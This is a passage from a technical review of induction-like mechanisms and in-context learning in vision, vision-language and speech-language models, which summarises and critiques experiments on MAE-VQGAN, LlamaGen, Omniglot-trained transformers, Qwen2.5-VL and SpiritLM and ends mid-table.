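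MAE-VQGAN is a ViT that receives the grid as 14 by 14 patches, so each cell is 7 by 7 patches. For every blank patch, it chooses one entry from a codebook, a fixed list of visual tokens, and a decoder turns the chosen tokens into pixels. It learned to do this on 88,645 figures from computer-vision papers.

To fill a blank patch where the second cat's ear belongs, an induction-like mechanism would start from the ear in the query photograph, seven columns to the left. It would find a patch in the top photograph that also shows an ear, and copy the white patch seven columns to the right of that one. The "next" item is then seven patches away instead of one, and an offset head with a jump of seven could do the marking. Alternatively, the model could use the top row to form a compressed code for the task, "paint the animal white", and then outline the second cat without looking up any individual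 patch.

Bar and colleagues scored the masks by their overlap with the true ones. Copying the example's mask unchanged into the blank cell averaged 14.9%, and MAE-VQGAN averaged 27.2%. The model therefore doesn't just copy the whole cell, but it might still copy patch by patch. Attention from a blank patch was strongest at the corresponding part of the query photograph, and it moved when the researchers rearranged the grid. Patch-by-patch copying and a task code both require that step, so the attention maps don't distinguish between them. The training data are a reason to suspect a task code. The same architecture scored 5.3% when trained only on ordinary photographs, whereas MAE-VQGAN's training data included figures from vision papers, which often show photographs beside their masks. The model may have learned segmentation from those figures, in which case the example only has to indicate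 which task to perform.

### Visual task vectors

In *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) directly tested the idea of a task code. They ran MAE-VQGAN on grids for several tasks, recorded the output of every attention head at every position, and averaged them separately for each task. Averaging removes most of what is specific to one photograph and keeps what the grids for a task have in common. They then gave the model a query photograph with no example and replaced the outputs of selected heads at selected positions with the averages.

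The model has 512 heads, which allow too many combinations to test each one. Hojel and colleagues therefore used a search algorithm that tries random selections of heads and gradually favours those that reduce the error on ten images with known answers.

| Task | Measure | One example in the grid | No example, averages inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | overlap (higher is better) | 0.338 | 0.353 |
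| Brightening a dark image | error (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.458 |
| Colouring a grey image | error | 0.618 | 0.453 |
| Filling a hole | error | 0.550 | 0.480 |

A supplementary table gives 0.6 instead of 0.685 for brightening with one example, but the patched model would still be ahead. Inserting the averages at random positions cut the segmentation score to 0.170.

To see which heads carry task information, they divided the variation in each head's output across all tasks by its variation within a single task. Head 3 of layer 26, in the decoder, scored highest at 2.17, followed by head 3 of layer 11, in the encoder, at 1.08. Two heads picked at random scored 0.23 and 0.13. But inserting the averages at the highest-scoring positions without a search gave a segmentation score of only 0.150, so a head that distinguishes tasks well doesn't necessarily make the model perform them. The decoder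 mattered more than the encoder, as intervening in the decoder alone gave a score of 0.31, compared with 0.125 for the encoder alone and about 0.33 for both.

The patched runs contain no example to copy from, and the inserted vectors are averages over many photographs, so a code for the task must be enough to perform these four tasks without copying. This resembles what function-vector heads do in text models. When Hojel and colleagues put an example back into the patched model, hole-filling improved slightly and the other three tasks got slightly worse, which suggests that the example had little to add.

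That doesn't yet show that the unpatched model never copies. The search used ten known answers to choose the positions, so part of the improvement over the ordinary model may come from that extra supervision. More importantly, none of the four tasks requires copying. A better task would pair shapes with colours at random in every grid, for example circles with purple and triangles with green in one grid and the reverse in the next. An average over such grids can't contain the pairing for any one of them, so a model that succeeds has to get the pairing from the example in the same grid. The same test would suit newer generators that take grids of examples, such as the one in *VisualCloze* (2025).

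A follow-up by Hu and Sucholutsky (2026), *What You Show Is Not What You Get*, comes close to this test. It studies SegGPT, a segmentation model trained with randomised label colours so that it has to take the colours from the example. Hu and Sucholutsky found that SegGPT usually does this for the object that the example marks as the target, but much less reliably for everything else. In one test, the example showed a person in grey as the target and everything else, including a dog, in magenta. In the new photograph, SegGPT painted none of the dog magenta. When the dog became the target and kept its magenta label, SegGPT painted 90% of it magenta.

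A mechanism that matched dog to dog and copied the colour found there would have painted the dog magenta both times. In the first case, the model did distinguish the dog from its surroundings, since a probe on the last layer separated dog patches from the rest of the scene almost perfectly. The effect was smaller across 30 photographs, where becoming the target raised the share of the dog painted in its assigned colour by 21.1 percentage points on average and slightly lowered the share for the person. Hu and Sucholutsky conclude that examples assign roles and colours to kinds of region the model already recognises, subject to preferences from training. Some information about colour clearly passes from the example to the output, but they didn't trace which heads carry it.

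### What token-by-token generators attend to

Bar and colleagues also tried a model that predicts the missing tokens one at a time, line by line. It averaged 14.9% on segmentation, the same score as copying the example's mask. The match could be a coincidence, since on object detection the model scored 2.3%, far below the 12.8% from copying.

Among image models, those that generate images token by token are the most similar to text transformers. A tokenizer turns the image into a grid of codebook entries, and a transformer with a causal mask predicts them in reading order, starting from a class label or a text prompt. The induction circuit found in text transformers could run in such a model unchanged.

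*Understand Before You Generate* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that in the smallest version of LlamaGen, a widely used image generator, attention across layers and positions concentrates on the class label and adjacent patches. *Make It Efficient* (Xiang and Fan, 2025) found that in a larger version, attention to neighbours goes mainly to the preceding token and the one directly above. A marking head would have to attend to these neighbours, but a model would also get the colour and texture it needs to continue a surface from them, so the pattern isn't specific to induction.

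Removing tokens from memory gives stronger evidence than attention maps do. In *Autoregressive Image Generation Needs Only a Few Lines of Cached Tokens*, Qin, Lv and colleagues (2025) limited Janus-Pro-1B, which generates images of 576 tokens, to a sixth of its usual memory for image tokens. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better.

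| Image tokens kept in memory | FID |
|---|---|
| All | 23.9 |
| First tokens, recent lines and a selection from between | 22.9 |
| First tokens and recent lines only | 24.8 |
| No recent lines | 80.0 |
| No first tokens | 203.4 |

Xiang and Fan likewise cut LlamaGen's context from 576 tokens to 256 and saw FID move only from 2.62 to 2.64.

So these generators need little distant context to produce typical pictures, but they may still have induction heads. Losing such a head would matter only where an image repeats something, so it would hardly change the FID over thousands of ordinary pictures. The methods for choosing which tokens to discard could also spare the ones an induction head uses. Qin and colleagues discard the distant tokens that receive the least attention from the current line, which would probably keep a match that an induction head had found. Xiang and Fan discard tokens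 whose content resembles many others, which may still leave one copy of a repeated pattern.

### Why image tokens seldom repeat exactly

In text, a name that occurs twice usually produces the same tokens both times, and next-token training rewards a model for exploiting that. Image tokens are less stable. At each grid position $i$, the tokenizer's encoder computes a vector $z_i$, and the token is the index of the nearest codebook entry:

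$$s_i = \arg\min_j \lVert z_i - C_j \rVert^2$$

If an object moves by half a patch, $z_i$ changes, and even a slight change can move it across the border between two codebook entries. The new index is no more related to the old one than any other index would be. Yue and colleagues illustrate this with two slightly different views of one image that receive different tokens.

Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, measured the instability because it interferes with detecting a watermark in the tokens. They decoded 1,000 generated images to pixels, encoded them again and found that 66% of the tokens stayed the same, compared with 99.5% for text from a language model. The figure fell to 31% after strong JPEG compression and 1% after a crop. The crop figure exaggerates the problem, because the count compares tokens position by position and a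 crop moves the content to new positions. *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive Image Generation Models* (2025) also describes the mismatch between original and re-encoded tokens.

Exact induction works only if both tokens in a pair recur. If each token survives independently with probability 0.66, a pair survives with probability $0.66^2$, or about 0.44. At the JPEG rate, the probability is about 0.10. Independence is a simplification, and repeats within a real photograph differ from each other in other ways than a re-encoded image differs from its original. But the calculation gives some idea of how much less often exact matching would help an image generator than a language model.

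Flat areas such as clear sky may well repeat the same tokens, but there the model can copy the neighbouring patch without searching further back. A generator could also learn approximate matching, since codebook entries with different indices may have similar embeddings. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes something comparable in text models, where some heads copy exact tokens and others copy whole concepts.

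### A memory addressed by recent tokens

Engram, a module first built for language models, depends on the same kind of repetition. It adds a large table to the transformer and uses the last two or three tokens (an n-gram) to look up an entry. A learned gate between 0 and 1 sets how much of that entry the model adds to the residual stream. The table holds associations from training, so this is in-weight learning rather than induction, but it also works only if the most recent tokens are a useful lookup key.

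In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) first checked whether small blocks of tokens recur across images. With the MaskGIT-VQ tokenizer, they found almost no overlap except between near-duplicates, but with AliTok they found some at every level of image similarity. The amount of repetition a generator encounters therefore depends partly on its tokenizer. The researchers used AliTok for the rest of the study, which gave the Engram module a better chance of success.

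Every version with the module had a worse FID than an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters, which scored 2.02. In a trained model, closing the gate ruined the images (FID rose from 4.9 to 115), but a constant gate of 0.10 worked slightly better than the learned one, and a fully open gate worked worse. Wang and colleagues then addressed the table with tokens from other images. They report that some of these "donor" images were from the same class as the original and some from a different class. Both kinds changed the model's predictions by the same amount. Finally, they trained a model whose table contained fixed random numbers, and FID rose only from 2.43 to 2.53. They conclude that the module is a "gated architectural side-pathway" and doesn't really retrieve.

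The evidence is good that the table doesn't supply class-specific content, but weaker on whether the address matters at all. An image of the same class will rarely have the same two or three tokens in the same place, so both kinds of donor supplied a wrong address, and both changed about a third of the model's five most likely tokens. Donors picked at random did somewhat more damage, although Wang and colleagues group them with the other two. Even a table of fixed random numbers gives each n-gram a recognisable code, apart from collisions, and the trained layers around the table can learn to use that code. The study covers one fairly small generator, and an attention head that searches the current image could help even where a table built in training adds nothing.

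### A repeated-token test for a generator

Testing for an induction head is easier here than in an image encoder, because a generator already predicts tokens. For a generator with a 16 by 16 grid and a codebook of 4,096 entries, one could fill the grid with random tokens, with one strip of about 40 tokens occurring twice, and feed them directly to the transformer, bypassing the tokenizer. Outside the second copy of the strip, the average error can't fall below $\ln 4096$, about 8.3 nats. From the second token of that copy to its end, a model with working induction should do much better.

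The distance between the two copies has to vary, as in the tile test for encoders. A second version should repeat vertical strips, because the token above may serve as the "previous" token just as well as the one on the left. A model might fail on random tokens merely because they look nothing like a photograph. Repeating a strip of tokens from a real photograph would reduce that risk. Pasting the same strip into the pixels instead, half a patch off the grid, would show how much copying the tokenizer prevents.

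The test should measure copying as well as attention. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) ran the standard text version of the test on models with 1.7 billion parameters. It found 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models and only 4 in models with a dedicated copying component, yet the models with that component copied better.

No one seems to have published results of this test on an image generator. A first attempt should use a model trained only on images, such as the version of LlamaGen that generates images from class labels. Janus-Pro also processes text, so any induction heads in it could have come from learning language.

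## Small transformers that learn labels for images from context

Inexact repeats are less of a problem when a separate encoder first turns each whole image into a single vector. A transformer can then process a sequence of images and labels much as it processes text, and several groups have trained small models on such sequences to find out when an induction circuit forms. The input alternates images $x$ and labels $\ell$ and ends with one more image, whose label the model has to give:

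$$x_1,\ \ell_1,\ x_2,\ \ell_2,\ \dots,\ x_N,\ \ell_N,\ x_q$$

This task is associative recall with images as the stored keys, labels as the stored values and $x_q$ as the query token. An induction circuit would add information about each image to the label token that follows it, find the label tokens whose image information resembles $x_q$, and copy their labels. The match still has to be approximate if the query is a new image from the same class. But each label comes directly after its image, so "the previous token" has one clear meaning, unlike on a grid of patches.

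### Looking a label up or remembering it

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) set up this task with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Every sequence had eight image-label pairs and a query. A character kept the same label throughout training, so whenever the query's character also appeared in the context, their 12-layer transformer could either look up the label there or use one it had memorised over many sequences.

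To test in-context learning, they showed the model four drawings each of two characters absent from training, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. To test in-weight learning, they showed it familiar characters and never included the query's character in the context.

Two properties of the training data, burstiness and a large number of characters, favoured looking the label up. In a "bursty" sequence, the query's character appeared three times in the context, and so did one other character, which prevented the model from just giving the most common label. The larger the share of bursty sequences in training, the better the model learned from context and the worse it memorised. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, and adding rotated and mirrored copies, for a total of 12,800, strengthened it. Neither property was enough without the other. The model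 trained on 1,600 characters had memorised less even after the same number of exposures per character, so although seeing each character less often slows memorising, it can't be the whole reason.

Adding noise to the drawings increased the variation within each class. This tended to increase in-context learning, even though the mechanism depends on matching, because the noise hampered memorising more than it hampered matching.

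Most models did well at either memorising labels or learning them from context and poorly at the other, and some lost their early in-context learning as training went on. The exception was a model trained on skewed data, in which a character's frequency was proportional to $1/r^\alpha$, where $r$ is its rank from most to least common. At $\alpha = 1$, the model kept both abilities, memorising the labels of common characters and looking up those of rare ones in the context. Word frequencies in natural languages have roughly the same skew.

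### How the circuit forms

These experiments measured behaviour and left the mechanism open. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, made the task simple enough to examine the network itself. He replaced the images with random vectors. Each class $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$, and an item of that class is

$$x = \frac{\mu_k + \varepsilon\,\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

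where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise and $\varepsilon$ sets how much the items of a class differ. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. It reproduced the effects of burstiness, number of classes, variation and skew.

In-context accuracy rose slowly at first and then jumped. During the slow phase, the network learned to choose one of the labels in the context at random. When the context contains 8 of the 32 labels, this raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. At the jump, the first head began to attend from each label to the item before it, and the second head began to attend from the query to the correct label. Reddy built an induction head by hand with only two adjustable numbers, one for each of these attention patterns, and put the same classifier on top. This model reproduced all the effects of the data, which is good evidence that the circuit accounts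 for them in this network.

A simplified formula for the training loss explains the order of events. Suppose the context has $N$ different labels out of a possible $L$. Let $p$ be the strength with which a label attends to the item before it, $m$ the strength with which the query attends to a matching mark, and $c$ how well the classifier recognises the label vectors. Then

$$\text{loss} = \log\!\big(1 + (N-1)\,e^{-z} + (L-N)\,e^{-z'}\big)$$

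$$z = \frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,c, \qquad z' = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,c, \qquad y = m\,\frac{e^{p}}{e^{p}+N}$$

Here $z$ is the correct label's lead over the wrong labels in the context, and $z'$ is its lead over the labels outside the context. When all three strengths start at zero, only changing $c$ reduces the loss. Raising $c$ increases $z'$ even without an attention pattern, because the query receives an even mixture of the labels in the context and the classifier can rule out the rest. Once $c$ is above zero, raising $m$ starts to help, and once $m$ is above zero, so does raising $p$. Each gain makes the next one steeper, which produces the jump.

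If every possible label appears in the context, then $L = N$, the last term in the loss disappears, and nothing reduces the loss at the starting point. When Reddy tried this with a hand-built induction head, only two of six runs learned to use the context properly, and the other four settled slowly on a worse solution. The full network didn't learn the task reliably either.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used Omniglot again in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* to test directly how the parts of the circuit depend on each other. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences with two characters, each shown once, and assigned new random labels every time so that memorising a character's label was useless. Accuracy stalled at 50%, the rate expected from guessing between the two labels, and then rose abruptly to 99.99%. The model also worked on characters and pairs of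 labels that were not in its training data. In the standard version, each character had only one drawing, so the query was identical to one of the images in the context and the circuit did not have to match different drawings of the same character.

Their method, clamping, holds chosen parts of the network at the correct computation throughout training while the rest learns. When they supplied marking and either matching or copying, the network learned the remaining step quickly, with almost no plateau. The long plateau and abrupt rise came from having to learn the parts together. More characters delayed matching without affecting copying, while more labels did the reverse. Earlier work had concentrated on matching and treated copying as easy.

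They also found that several of the eight heads in the second layer acted as induction heads, with a good deal of redundancy among them. Removing the strongest one reduced accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other made almost no difference. The strongest head on its own still reached 98% accuracy. Removing a head can therefore have little effect even when that head can do nearly the whole task.

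Longer contexts delay the circuit considerably. Muşat and colleagues proved that, in a simplified transformer, the time until the circuit emerges grows with the square of the context length. In experiments on associative recall, *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) found that this time grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs made it almost five times as long.

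### Networks without attention

Chan and colleagues also trained a plain recurrent network and an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what information it keeps, on their image sequences. Both had the same depth, width and number of parameters as the transformer. In a wide search over training settings, neither did better than chance at in-context learning. Both were also worse than the transformer at memorising, so learning by memorising instead does not explain their failure to learn from context.

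Later work shows that this is not a general limit of recurrent networks. *Is attention required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) compared 13 architectures, including both of these recurrent types, convolutional networks and Mamba. All 13 learned from context in the easiest versions of associative recall, linear regression and the classification of Gaussian vectors. However, the older recurrent networks succeeded only with a few lucky combinations of training settings, and the best models on the hardest recall task were transformers and newer attention-free designs.

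The training data probably explains much of the difference in results. In the three tasks used by Lee and colleagues, the associations are new in every sequence, so a network can reduce its error only by using the context. The networks of Chan and colleagues could also reduce their error by memorising. Recurrent networks can therefore learn from context, but they didn't gain this ability from the mixed training that produced it in a transformer.

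Networks with neither attention nor recurrence can also learn labels from context. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), stacks of fully connected layers, on Reddy's task. With 2,048 classes and eight examples per context, the MLPs reached almost zero error using about as much computation as a transformer. They handled new classes and swapped labels, and like transformers they shifted from memorising to using the context as the number of classes grew. They did worse on linear regression, and failed altogether with more than 26 examples in the context.

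These MLPs pass the behavioural test, but that is little evidence of how information flows inside them. An MLP has separate weights for every position in a fixed-length input, so it could compare the query directly with the item in each slot and select the label next to the one that matches. The labels would then not need to carry information about their items. This solution would be hard to extend to sequences of varying length, which an induction circuit handles without new weights.

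### Adding a second kind of data

Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, extended Reddy's task to two modalities, or kinds of data. The primary modality stands in for text and the secondary one for images, although both consist of random vectors from the formula above. Each example is now a triple:

$$x_1,\ x'_1,\ \ell_1,\ \dots,\ x_N,\ x'_N,\ \ell_N,\ x_q,\ x'_q$$

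Here $x_i$ is the primary item, $x'_i$ the secondary item, and $\ell_i$ the label they share. The transformer has two layers and uses the activation function, normalisation and position encoding of current language models. Huang and colleagues first train it on primary items and labels alone, then add the secondary items through a projector, a small network that maps them into the space of the primary vectors. They then train the projector and the transformer together.

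Two scores track the circuit. For a sequence of $T$ tokens, the previous-token strength is the average attention from each token to the one before it:

$$\text{PH} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i} a_{\,i \to i-1}$$

The induction strength is the average attention from the last token to the labels of examples in the query's class, where $P$ is the set of positions of those labels:

$$\text{Ind} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P} a_{\,q \to j}$$

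Attention weights sum to one, so with four matching labels even a perfect induction head scores only 0.25. Scores from runs with different burstiness are therefore not directly comparable.

With one modality, models with rotary position encoding had weaker previous-token heads, less distinct induction heads and lower in-context accuracy than models with absolute encoding. Absolute encoding adds a separate vector for each position. Rotary encoding, used in many current language models, instead rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the attention score reflects the distance between two tokens. Huang and colleagues suggest that rotation makes it harder to single out the token one step back. The gap between the two encodings nearly closed with enough classes and repeats and only eight examples in the context, so rotary encoding makes the circuit harder to learn but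 not impossible.

With one modality, larger models also needed more varied data to reach 95% in-context accuracy, and adding heads raised the requirement faster than adding layers. The proposed explanation is that more heads give the model more room to memorise which class has which label. This fits the trade-off that Chan and colleagues found, but it is an interpretation of the accuracy curves, unsupported by any intervention on the extra heads. The models were also very small and trained to convergence on a fixed set of classes, so the result is weak evidence about whether a language model trained on far more varied text would lose in-context learning as it grows.

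With two modalities, the effect of size reversed, and larger models needed less variety in the secondary data to reach the same accuracy. By then the transformer had already learned to use the context, and the extra capacity may have helped it fit the new vectors into the existing circuit.

The same head start would explain the main result, that 256 secondary classes were enough for high in-context accuracy after pretraining on 8,192 primary classes. The scores are consistent with this account. Across runs with one modality, in-context accuracy correlated most strongly with previous-token strength (0.72), followed by induction strength (0.61). Across runs with two modalities, it correlated most strongly with induction strength (0.70), followed by previous-token strength (0.58). After pretraining, the induction head changed while the previous-token head stayed much the same.

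### Knockouts and the level of chance

Correlations don't show whether the model needs these heads, so Huang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring head of each kind by setting its attention to zero. In a separate experiment, they left the network intact and replaced all the vectors of one modality with zeros.

| Condition | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.970 |
| Previous-token head removed | 0.199 |
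| Induction head removed | 0.062 |
| Secondary vectors set to zero | 0.336 |
| Primary vectors set to zero | 0.063 |
| For comparison: random choice among the 16 secondary labels | 0.0625 |

Without the induction head, the model does no better than a random choice among all 16 labels. If it could still use the context to tell which labels were present, it could beat 1/16 by choosing one of those. Removing this one head therefore seems to remove all the information the model gets from the context about the answer, including more than the link between an item and its label. The effect is much larger than that of any single knockout in the Omniglot model of Singh and colleagues, where several heads could do the same job.

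The 19.9% figure for the previous-token head is harder to interpret. Without marks, an induction head could still attend to the labels in general and copy one of them. In the default setting, eight examples come from two classes, so a random choice between their labels would be right about half the time. If the knockouts used that setting, losing the marks alone should not have lowered accuracy as far as 19.9%. The induction head may have also spread its attention over the items, or the zeroed output may have disturbed the second layer in some other way. Replacing the head's output with its average would help distinguish these explanations.

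Together, the knockouts show that the model depends on both heads, in the order that an induction circuit requires. They don't show that the mark on a label carries the identity of its item, which an interchange intervention on those marks could test.

### Which modality does the circuit use?

In a triple, the secondary item is directly before the label, and the primary item is two steps before it. During pretraining, the primary item was directly before the label. The model could therefore keep its one-step head and mark labels with secondary items, or learn a two-step head and continue to mark them with primary items.

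Huang and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the one-step head, because two-step attention in the first layer had a "negligible" correlation with accuracy. But their appendix lists that correlation as 0.48, not far below the 0.58 for one-step attention. The scores alone aren't enough to determine which item the labels carry.

Setting the primary vectors to zero reduced accuracy to chance, even though the secondary vectors should be enough if labels carry information from secondary items and the final secondary item is matched against it. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the circuit remains tied to the space of the primary vectors. For example, the head might compare the query's primary item with secondary items that the projector has mapped close to their primary counterparts. But training never included zeros in place of primary items, so the network may fail on them for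 reasons unrelated to induction. Replacing the primary items with ordinary ones from random classes would be a fairer test.

The 33.6% accuracy without secondary vectors is well above 1/16, so the model still uses some information from the context. But it is below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so it isn't evidence that the primary items alone are enough to find the right example.

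Training from scratch on both modalities reverses their roles. With each class appearing four times in the context, in-context accuracy was as follows:

| Secondary classes | 2,048 primary classes | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4,096 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 8,192 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 16,384 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

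Adding primary classes barely changes accuracy, but going from 4,096 to 8,192 secondary classes raises it by about 0.3 or more in every column. One run in the table is an outlier, at 0.58. When classes appear only once per context, no combination scores above 0.31.

Huang and colleagues attribute the reversal to token order. A network trained from scratch most easily learns to mark each label with the item directly before it, which is the secondary one. The circuit then has to match secondary items, so varied secondary data matter most. In the two-stage procedure, the network builds its circuit around primary items before any secondary ones appear.

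This is plausible, but the modalities also differ in that the secondary vectors have half as many dimensions and pass through a projector. Putting the secondary item first in every triple would test whether position is responsible, since the roles should then switch again. If the explanation is right, which modality is primary depends on the training history and the layout of the sequence.

### What Gaussian vectors leave out

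The random vectors make matching almost trivial. With the default $\varepsilon = 0.1$, two items of the same class have an average cosine similarity of about $1/(1+\varepsilon^2)$, or 0.99. Two secondary items of different classes have an average similarity of zero, with a typical deviation of $1/\sqrt{32}$, about 0.18. Real images are much less well separated. Two breeds of dog look alike, and a change of light or viewpoint can alter a picture more than a change of class does, whereas the noise in these vectors is equally strong in every direction.

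Part of this difficulty comes from the encoder, because an induction head can only match inputs that the encoder has already made similar. When Huang and colleagues raised the number of secondary dimensions from 32 to 512, in-context accuracy fell, and a standard measure of similarity between the two modalities' representations fell from 0.16 to 0.07. Adding a pretrained ViT encoder improved accuracy more than using a larger projector with the same number of parameters. With Omniglot images as the secondary modality, in-context accuracy rose with the encoder's accuracy at recognising characters.

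The main asymmetry also appeared with Omniglot, where 256 characters were again enough after pretraining on 8,192 primary classes. The evidence from Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs, is weaker. The researchers froze the transformer and an encoder previously trained on 64 classes, then trained only the projector. With 16 classes in training and four repeats per context, accuracy reached about 0.58. They count this as support for the asymmetry, but if the contexts again held eight examples from two classes, guessing between the two labels would give about 0.5. Both experiments still used Gaussian vectors for the primary modality, so neither tested real images together with real text.

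The two Gaussian modalities share only their labels. A photograph and its caption share much more, which might make them easier to align but also gives a model more ways to answer without using the examples. Huang and colleagues expect real modalities to be harder to align, on balance, than the ones in their task. They also looked for the same heads in Qwen2.5-VL, a pretrained vision-language model.

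The setup also simplifies the marking step, because every image is one token and, in the one-modality task, sits directly before its label. When an image takes up many patch tokens, a head that looks one step back from the label reaches only the last patch, or a word between the image and the label. The model then has to gather the image's content into that token first, or mark the label in some other way.

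## Pretrained vision-language and speech-language models

This gathering problem also arises in large vision-language models, because a single image may take up hundreds of tokens. Developers usually build such a model by connecting an existing image encoder, such as CLIP, to an existing language model trained on text, with a small network called an adapter between them. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers typically freeze both networks at first and train only the adapter, which converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can take as input. They then train the language model to follow instructions about images. In LLaVA-1.5, an image of 336 by 336 pixels becomes 576 vectors, which enter the language model alongside the vectors for the words.

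Each attention head in the language model applies the same query, key and value matrices to every vector, whether it came from a word or an image patch. An induction circuit learned on text therefore also runs on images, but it may not find anything useful. It can match two photographs of a cat only if their vectors are similar in the part that the head's query and key matrices use. This is a weaker requirement than translating each photograph into the word "cat". The difference matters because, as Bi and colleagues point out, image tokens occupy a different region of the vector space from words.

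SpiritLM makes speech more like text by using an encoder called HuBERT to turn audio into units from a fixed list. A version of the language model Llama-2-7B then predicts these units as it predicts words. A recurring sound can therefore produce exactly the same token twice, which almost never happens with image vectors.

### Induction heads in Qwen2.5-VL

After their experiments on small transformers, Huang and colleagues looked for the same two kinds of head in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with 36 layers of 16 heads. They compared it with Qwen2.5-3B, the text model it is based on. In their test, Open-MI, the model sees two labelled images and has to label a third. For the text model, they replaced each example image with the name of the object in it. They ranked the heads by the same previous-token and induction scores as before.

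Four of the vision-language model's top five previous-token heads were among the text model's top ten, and seven of its top ten were among the text model's top twenty. If the two models' rankings of their 576 heads were unrelated, each overlap would average less than one head. The paper's main text reports the seven-in-ten overlap for both kinds of head, but the appendix reports it only for previous-token heads, so the evidence of inheritance is clearer for the marking step than for the matching step.

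Some overlap is unsurprising because training began from the text model's weights and attending one token back is useful in almost any sequence. These heads also may not all mark labels for a later induction head. One of the top five is in layer 31 of 36, so it could mark labels only for heads in the last few layers.

To see whether the model depends on the heads, Huang and colleagues set the outputs of the top five of each kind to zero and tested the model on 50 new queries. The intervals below, which are not from the paper, are approximate 95% ranges that assume the 50 queries are independent.

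| Condition | Accuracy | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.74 | 0.62–0.86 |
| Top five previous-token heads removed | 0.65 | 0.52–0.78 |
| Top five induction heads removed | 0.58 | 0.44–0.72 |
| All ten removed | 0.56 | 0.42–0.70 |
| Guessing between the two labels | 0.50 | |

### Fifty queries and no random-head control

The intervals overlap a good deal. At an accuracy of 0.74, the standard error is

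$$\sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{50}} \approx 0.06$$

If the runs were independent, the drop would be about one standard error of the difference after removing the previous-token heads and about 1.7 standard errors after removing the induction heads.

The runs used the same queries, however, so a better test would count how many answers changed in each direction. The drop from 0.74 to 0.58 is a drop from 37 correct answers to 29. If eight answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, chance alone would produce such a lopsided result less than 1% of the time. If twelve went from right to wrong and four went the other way, the figure would be about 8%. Huang and colleagues report only the totals, which fit either case.

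The paper concludes that the induction heads have the larger causal effect, but the gap of 0.07 between the two knockouts amounts to three or four of the 50 queries. The 0.65 figure may be an average over several runs, since 50 queries marked right or wrong can give 0.64 or 0.66 but not 0.65. The paper also gives the same model an accuracy of 58.75% on Open-MI in a comparison of model sizes, without explaining the difference from 0.74. If the lower figure were the right baseline, removing the induction heads would have barely reduced accuracy.

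A larger problem is that Huang and colleagues did not remove random heads as a control. Their "random baseline" of 0.50 is the accuracy of guessing. Removing any five or ten heads might reduce accuracy somewhat. Comparing the result with the removal of several random sets of heads from the same layers, on a few hundred queries, would take little compute and show whether the choice of heads matters.

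Even taken at face value, the result differs from the one in the small transformer, where removing one induction head reduced accuracy to the level of guessing among all 16 possible labels. Here the model still gave the correct label 56% of the time with ten heads removed, much more often than it should if it had lost access to the labels. Other heads probably still retrieve the two labels, and the knockouts may have mainly impaired the model's ability to choose between them.

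Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 100 Open-MI examples for 500 steps. Attention from the top five induction heads to the labels rose together with accuracy, while the previous-token heads hardly changed. The model always answered with a label from the context, before and after fine-tuning, so it improved only at choosing the right one. They had seen the same pattern when they added a second modality to the small transformers. But they measured accuracy on only 16 examples, so one answer changes it by more than six percentage points, and the sharper attention could be a by-product of better image representations. The model had also completed its multimodal training before the experiment, so the results show how further training on one task changes the heads, and only indirectly how they came to work on images.

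A third prediction, that larger language models should be better at learning from multimodal examples, held in two families of models. Across six tasks, Qwen2.5-VL gained 2.3 points on average when scaled from 3 to 7 billion parameters, and IDEFICS gained 10.5 points when scaled from 9 to 80 billion. Larger models tend to improve for many reasons, so this is a weak test of the mechanism. Huang and colleagues themselves call the step from their small transformers to large models a "qualitative bridge".

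### Prefix matching on speech and text

The evidence from speech is firmer, partly because the tokens repeat exactly and partly because the researchers did remove random heads. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well SpiritLM reads sentences aloud. A prompt gave one or more example sentences, each as text followed by speech, and then a new sentence as text only. In the basic condition, the examples shared no words with the new sentence, so "the boy judged the adult" could come before "a secretary forgets a cousin". A speech recogniser transcribed the output, and the researchers measured the word error rate and the share of content words SpiritLM got right. One example clearly improved the results, a second helped a little more, and further examples made no difference.

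To find induction heads, they computed prefix-matching scores on the prompts themselves, separately for speech and text:

$$\text{PM}_m = \frac{1}{N_m}\sum_{i} a_{\,i \,\to\, j(i)+1}$$

Here $m$ is the modality, $N_m$ is the number of tokens of that modality, $i$ runs over the repeated ones, and $j(i)$ is the position of the earlier occurrence. The baseline was attention to a random earlier token. Natural prompts could favour heads that do something other than matching, but the standard test with repeated random tokens gave a similar distribution of scores across heads.

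Pouw and colleagues then defined six groups of heads and set the output of each group to zero in turn.

| Group | Heads | Effect of removal on reading aloud |
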